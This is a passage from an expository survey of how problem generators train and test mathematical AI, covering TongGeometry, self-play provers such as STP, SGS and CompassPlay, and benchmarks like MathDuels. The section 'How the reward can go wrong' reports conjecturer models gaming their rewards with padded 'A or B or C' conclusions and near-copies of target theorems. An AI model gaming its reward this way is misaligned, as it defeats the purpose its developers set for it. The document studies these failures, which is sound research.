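InternGeometry's experiments are still the best evidence that the choice of problems matters, because they hold the number of problems fixed. But they concern difficulty, and they apply to a model that has to find its own solutions. TongGeometry's models receive the auxiliary construction with every problem, so they can learn something even from problems they could never have solved. Training on hard problems might therefore harm them much less.

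The experiments also don't test the kind of selection TongGeometry uses, which favours symmetry and the habits of human authors. InternGeometry's generator starts from randomly drawn figures, with rough guidance about complexity, and keeps the goals that need an auxiliary construction. InternGeometry still solved 44 of 50 problems, so a solver doesn't seem to need elegant training problems. GenesisGeo's result also suggests this.

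The main text of the TongGeometry preprint doesn't compare training on guided problems with training on random ones. Comparing TongGeometry with AlphaGeometry doesn't isolate the effect of guidance either, because their engines and models also differ. To measure that effect, the team would have to train the same models on the same number of tokens from an unguided search. If the score on MO-TG-225 stayed near 183, guided search would be valuable for proposing problems but unimportant for training solvers.

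ByteDance's results support TongGeometry's approach as a whole, but they also don't show how much each part contributes. Seed-Geometry kept the guided search and the canonical form and solved 22 of 39 hard problems from the IMO shortlists of 2000 to 2022. AlphaGeometry2 solved 19 but did not attempt all 39.

### Which systems are public

GenesisGeo's problems are public, but TongGeometry's were not in 2025 and apparently still aren't. Neither the journal article's abstract nor the article's entry on BIGAI's website mentions a release of code or problems. The later version of *GenesisGeo* gives TongGeometry's score only for IMO-AG-30, which suggests that GenesisGeo's researchers couldn't run TongGeometry on the larger sets.

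The journal article emphasises that TongGeometry needs only consumer-grade hardware, but that is of little use to a teacher or student who can't obtain the program.

The journal version of the AlphaGeometry2 paper links to code, although Zhao and colleagues write that the system's developers have released neither code nor models. The GenesisGeo researchers tested AlphaGeometry2's deduction engine but say the trained models are unavailable. Zhao and colleagues promise to release InternGeometry's model, data and engine.

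Other researchers can already study the effect of quantity by training separate models on 1%, 10% and all of GenesisGeo's problems. To compare guided with random problems, they would need a sample of TongGeometry's configurations. Judging by the size of GenesisGeo's training set, a few million would be enough, which is less than a tenth of what the TongGeometry team has.

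## Problem posing in the training and testing of mathematical AI

The geometry solvers in the previous section learned from problems that a program had generated in advance. In other systems, the program that poses the problems also learns, so its problems can get harder as the solver improves. Most of this work uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and covers much more of mathematics than plane geometry. Generated problems may also be useful for testing AI systems, because the best systems now score full marks at the IMO.

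### Why human problems run out

Programs can learn to prove theorems in Lean by training on their own successful attempts, as InternGeometry did in geometry. They learn nothing from a theorem they never prove. Suppose a program makes eight attempts at each theorem. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the program has less than a 1% chance of finding a proof. If each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance, that rises to about two in three.

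As a program trains on a fixed collection of theorems, the ones left unproved are increasingly those it has almost no chance of proving. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that when their program had proved about 11% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal mathematics problems, only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts at the remaining problems were correct, or about one in 19,000.

Having experts write more problems would help, but it is slow and expensive. The problems also need to be hard enough, since a program that practises only on school problems is unlikely to learn the techniques of university mathematics. A generator can supply problems of intermediate difficulty that help a solver progress from the problems it can already do to those it can't. InternGeometry's results showed how much such problems can matter in geometry.

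### Minimo and the Self-play Theorem Prover

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, starts with the axioms of a mathematical domain and an untrained language model. The model writes mathematical statements and then tries to prove them. An untrained model would normally write gibberish, so the program allows only symbols that keep each statement well formed. The model learns to pose statements that are hard but that it can still prove, and they get harder as it gets better at proving. Dong and Ma point out that Minimo worked in a simplified setting with a limited choice of proof steps, and that its training lasted only five rounds.

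Their own system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), starts with a trained language model and ran for more than 50 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The program takes a theorem it has already proved and picks out a lemma that the proof uses.
2. The model writes a new conjecture related to both.
3. The same model makes many attempts to prove the conjecture. It spends an equal share of its computing time on unproved problems from the human collection.
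4. The program checks the proofs. It uses the correct ones to improve the model's proving and the best conjectures to improve its posing.

A conjecture counts as good if at least one proof attempt succeeds but no more than a quarter do. Its proof must also use the chosen lemma, which keeps the conjecture close to the original theorem, and the conjecture must pass some filters for elegance.

The model proved at least 47% of its conjectures, so it had far more proofs to learn from than the human problems alone could provide. In the main experiment, it wrote 3.6 million conjectures and about 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. The final model solved only eight of 644 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students, with 3,200 attempts at each.

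### A system with a poser, a solver and a judge

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that systems of this kind stop improving in long runs because the generated problems get worse. To address this, their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a judge.

SGS uses three copies of a language model that already writes Lean proofs. The *conjecturer* poses problems, the *solver* tries to prove them, and the *guide* judges their quality. The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. One round works as follows:

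1. For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the conjecturer writes a related but easier problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem and every new problem, and Lean checks the results.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems where at most half of its attempts succeeded.
4. The guide scores each new problem. It gives high scores to problems that are relevant to the unproved theorem and have a simple conclusion and no unnecessary conditions.
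5. The conjecturer trains on a reward that depends on the solver's results and the guide's score.

If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and *g* is the guide's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

(1 − *s*) × *g*.

There are two exceptions. The reward is zero if every attempt fails, since the problem may be false or far too hard. It is also zero if the problem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The following example uses invented guide scores and assumes that only the last problem is among the easiest 30%.

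| New problem | Successful attempts | 1 − *s* | *g* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but impossible | 0 of 8 | Set to 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clear and hard | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Clear and moderately hard | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Contrived and hard | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Clear and trivial | 8 of 8 | Set to 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Because the reward is the product of two numbers, both numbers must be high for a problem to get a high reward. If the program added them instead, the contrived problem in the table would get 1.075 and the impossible one 0.9.

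Bailey and colleagues estimate from the solver's progress that its final success rate would be 7% higher than that of the same solver without generated problems. SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that this baseline solver never proved, although it made about twice as many attempts in total.

The solver has seven billion parameters, but after 200 rounds it had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison favors SGS, because the larger model had four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one trained for 200 rounds on the same theorems, with eight attempts in each round. The experiment shows that generated problems can help a solver with a particular set of targets, but it doesn't measure how much the solver improved on problems outside that set.

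### How the reward can go wrong

A conjecturer learns to produce problems that earn a reward, and these may not help the solver. Trivial problems are the easiest to prevent, because a rule can exclude any problem the solver nearly always proves. Contrived problems are harder to prevent.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer began to write conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of generated problems with such a conclusion rose above 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of theorems in the human collection, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long as the human ones. This form probably earns more reward because "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is, so the conjecturer can put one provable claim among several unprovable ones. The solver often fails while it looks for the right part, so the problem counts as hard even though the proof may contain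 nothing new.

Without the guide, the solver had more usable problems to train on but proved fewer of the target theorems. Its estimated final success rate fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small loss given that the estimates varied by up to 1.1% when the researchers left out part of the data. A version with no guide that also didn't show the conjecturer any unproved theorems did worse. It produced many hard problems, but they didn't help the solver prove the target theorems.

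Repetition is another danger. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied. Dong and Ma had tried to prevent this by removing duplicate starting points and some of those whose lemma came up too often.

*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes a more precise reward for posing problems. A solver can learn different things from two problems that it finds equally hard. An earlier system, SOAR, tests whether new problems help by training a copy of the solver on them and checking whether it improves on the target problems, but this requires many extra training runs.

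CompassPlay estimates the benefit without the extra runs. For any solved problem, a program can calculate the direction in which training would change the model's parameters. If *v* is this direction for the new problem and *w* is the direction for the target, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|).

The cosine is close to 1 when both problems would change the model in nearly the same way. In the Lean experiments, the target was a theorem the solver had already proved. The conjecturer could see its statement, so the best way to match the direction was to resubmit that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of their starting theorem. In a separate check, 77.5% were identical to the starting theorem except for the names of theorems and variables.

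The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the share of words and symbols that the conjecture and its starting theorem have in common. If the two contain 20 different words and symbols between them and share 18, *J* is 0.9 and the conjecture keeps a tenth of its reward. The proportion of near-copies then stayed below 0.5%.

With this correction, the solver took 93 rounds and 40% less computing time to prove as many theorems as a version with a difficulty reward proved in 150 rounds. By round 150, it had proved 2,031 theorems and the other version 2,010, so the correction mainly saved time. Each result comes from a single run.

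In a separate experiment, *CompassPlay* tested whether training with programming problems also helped with mathematics. The average score was 50.4% with the new reward, 47.7% with a reward for difficulty alone, and 48.0% with no reward for posing. Rewarding difficulty alone therefore brought no benefit in mathematics.

The solver can also cause a failure. Bailey and colleagues tried another training method that made the solver write almost the same proof on every attempt, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it had no basis for improving.

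### Generators that do not learn

A problem generator that doesn't learn can't come to favour whichever problems earn a reward. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses such a generator for its hardest problems. AlphaProof first trained on millions of human problems that software had translated into Lean. When it can't solve a problem, it trains on millions of variants of that problem and tries again. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed version of the language model Gemini writes the variants. Together with a version of AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 IMO, as Nature Asia (2025) reports.

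TongGeometry's generator doesn't learn either. It finished its search without any information about which problems the language models could solve.

| System | What poses the problems | Does it learn from the solver? | Who or what finds the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | The model that also proves them | Yes | The solver |
| STP | The model that also proves them | Yes | The solver |
| AlphaProof, on hard problems | A fixed language model | No | The solver |
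| SGS | A copy of the solver's original model | Yes | The solver |
| TongGeometry | A search with fixed rules and statistics | No | The deduction engine, before training |

The last column shows an advantage of TongGeometry. Each of its problems comes with an auxiliary construction that works, so it is useful from the start, whereas a problem generated by the other systems is of little use until the solver has proved it. This is possible because TongGeometry is restricted to plane geometry, where the engine can deduce as much as possible about a figure before choosing a goal. A Lean conjecturer has to write the statement first, without knowing whether it is true.

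The closest evidence of the disadvantages comes from a version of SGS whose conjecturer was never trained. It did better than a solver without generated problems, but worse than both full SGS and SGS without the guide. The number of useful new problems fell steadily because the solver soon learned to prove most of what this conjecturer could write.

TongGeometry should run out of useful problems much more slowly. Even if its solver could handle 99% of the 70.7 million distinct configurations, about 700,000 would remain, more than 50 times as many as InternGeometry needed for its whole training. It is more likely to run short of the rare problems with long chains of auxiliary points. A larger run of the same search would add more of these, but it would add far more problems with short chains.

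Fixed rules don't prevent contrived problems either, so TongGeometry needs its filter on goals, which does part of what the guide does in SGS. Human taste also influences both systems, through the statistics in TongGeometry and the guide's instructions in SGS. Bailey and colleagues wrote these instructions after reading problems generated in a long trial run and noting their flaws.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives some theoretical support for generators that don't learn. It treats mathematics as a network of related theorems and proves that a generator moving through it at random is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially, if the network is well connected and training gives the prover certain abilities. It also proposes a diversity measure that steers the generator away from needlessly complex theorems. The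 proof doesn't show that a random generator is enough for olympiad geometry, where most branches of the search tree lead to figures with nothing worth proving.

The TongGeometry team could combine the two approaches without training a new generator. If the replay buffer's scores also counted how often the solver failed on problems from a figure, the search would return to areas where the solver is still weak. The fixed rules would still guarantee that every problem has a proof.

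### Exams that AI has outgrown

Published problems make poor tests for language models. Competitions post their papers and solutions online, and developers train their models on text from the internet, so a model's training data may include the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new problems but has memorised the solutions to 30% of a test. It will score about 58%, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it is due to memorisation.

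A new contest avoids the leak. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that at the 2026 IMO, technology companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote's model earned its perfect score without human help. Richard Chen reports that the model is the lightest of the three in its family.

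NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that Huawei's model Celia also solved all six problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42. Two years earlier, Google's systems had needed two to three days to solve four problems.

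An exam on which six systems get full marks can't show which of them is best. The IMO's organisers could set harder problems, but the contest exists to test school students, most of whom already find it very hard. Other contests have the same limitation. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models also do well on new problems from the 2026 AIME, an American contest.

AI has also affected some exams for people. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports that, for the first time, students needed a perfect score to advance from Canada's Repêchage, a take-home test that can lead to the national IMO team. The organisers discontinued the test because of concerns about cheating. Bradford, a high school student, has seen little change at supervised contests.

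### Models that test each other

MathDuels, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, is named after the contests in which Renaissance mathematicians set problems for each other. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Fior's problems all relied on one type of cubic equation that he knew how to solve, so they became easy once Tartaglia found the method. A generated test can have the same weakness if its problems all depend on a few techniques.

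In MathDuels, 19 language models each wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Each model first planned how to make a problem in a given field difficult, then wrote one with a single mathematical expression as the answer, and finally made it harder.

If every solver's answer matched the author's, the problem stayed in the test. Otherwise, another model checked whether the problem had exactly one correct answer and what that answer was. This removed 11 of the 570 problems. The check can't detect a wrong answthat all the models share. The main checker, GPT-5.4, was also one of the competing models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions on whether to keep a problem matched its decisions in 97.5% of cases.

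Xu and colleagues then estimated the difficulty of each problem and the ability of each solver together, using the Rasch model from educational testing. If a solver has ability *s* and a problem has difficulty *d*, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*))).

The chance of a correct answer is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. The method finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. It doesn't use anyone's opinion of how hard a problem looks or the length of its proof.

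The results show that useful test problems are hard to write. About 39% of the problems did not separate the models, because every solver answered them correctly. In an experiment with the four best authors, the solvers' error rate was 5.1% for problems written in one step, 9.5% after planning, and 25.0% after a third stage that made the problems harder. Letting the solvers run code reduced the last figure only to 21.1%.

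Models that were good at solving problems weren't always good at writing them. Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver but wrote the easiest problems of all 19 models. The weakest solver, Gemini 3 Flash with little time to reason, was the eighth-best author. Bradford also finds that AI's skill at solving carries over poorly to writing good olympiad problems, even though GPT-6 took about three minutes to find a much cleaner solution to a problem that had taken him forty minutes.

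A test in which new models also write problems can get harder over time. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other models. The comparison covers 275 problems by the two newest models, but each model wrote only 30 for the main ranking, so the 275 must include extra problems.

The ranking is fairly rough, because statistical uncertainty means the average model could be anywhere within a range of about five places. The benchmark also provides little evidence about olympiad geometry, since its geometry problems come from university subjects such as differential geometry and topology.

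One of Xu and colleagues' examples fits Chi Zhang's idea that a good problem is easy to state but hard to prove. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of technical terms and a two-sentence problem about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon. The success rate was 17 out of 19 for the topology problem and 11 out of 19 for the colouring problem. Solvers could tell from the technical terms which theory to use, but the colouring problem gave no hint of how to begin.

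### Would TongGeometry's problems make a good test?

A generated test needs new problems, checkable answers, a reliable measure of difficulty, and no built-in advantage for particular methods. TongGeometry best meets the first requirement, because it can produce new problems with little compute. Its search found about nine distinct configurations per core-hour, so 200 would take roughly 21 core-hours, though selecting good ones would take more.

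A fresh problem may still contain a known theorem, as the nine-point lemma showed. The test should also use only one problem from each configuration, because a model that finds the shared auxiliary construction once has an advantage on the others. For the same reason, if the collection is split into training and test sets, all problems from the same configuration should go in the same set. Publishing the whole collection would help other researchers but would expose every problem in it, so the team would have to hold some back or generate a new set for each test.

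Checking the answers is hard. TongGeometry stores a proof of every problem, but a general language model will usually write a different one, so a grader can't just compare the two. Asking for a number instead would make marking easy. In the problem about the median and the incircle, for example, a question could give the sides AB = 7, AC = 8 and BC = 6 and ask for the ratio of AI to AD, which is 3/5. But the problem statement explains how to draw the figure step by step, so a model that can run code could calculate the coordinates of every point and measure the ratio without understanding why it is 3/5. Tools made little difference in MathDuels, but they could remove the difficulty of these problems altogether.

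The test must therefore require proofs. TongGeometry's own engine could check a proof made of facts in its language, but it could not accept the short trigonometric proof of the median theorem. Lean is a better choice because it can check algebra, trigonometry and classical geometry. Somebody would first have to translate the statements into Lean, including conditions that TongGeometry reads from the drawing, such as the order of points on a line.

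TongGeometry is weaker at measuring difficulty. Proof trace length depends on its own engine, and a model that uses coordinates may find a problem with a long trace easy. To calibrate the test, it would be better to estimate difficulty from how well several models, and students if possible, do on the problems, as in MathDuels. TongGeometry's scores could still help choose which problems to try out.

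The test would also need enough hard problems. It would need about 220 independent problems for the difference between a model that solves 90% and one that solves 95% to be twice the statistical error. If all the models solve the same two in five problems, as in MathDuels, the total has to be larger. Models that get full marks at the IMO may easily solve most olympiad-level problems. Choosing the problems with the longest proofs might not help, because a long proof can consist of routine steps, which are easy for a computer.

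The selection rules favour some solvers over others. TongGeometry's language models trained on problems that had passed the same rules, so their score on such a test would be weak evidence of how well they solve other geometry problems. MathDuels reduces this bias by using 19 authors and not testing any of them on its own problems. A geometry test could similarly mix problems from TongGeometry, GeoGen, GenesisGeo and people, and report the scores for each source separately.

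Even an unbiased geometry test would measure only one part of mathematical ability. In MathDuels, average scores ranged from 82.5% in discrete mathematics to 92.2% in probability and statistics, so a model's result in one field may not reliably predict its results in others.

The ten competition submissions are the easiest of TongGeometry's problems to try on a current model, but they have been public since December 2024 and may be in its training data. A fairer trial would use a few hundred of TongGeometry's unpublished problems alongside new problems by human authors, with the same time limit and proof rules. Experienced contestants could rate all of them without knowing their source. If models scored about as well on the generated problems as on human ones with the same ratings, TongGeometry could supply geometry problems for a test that developers renew every year.
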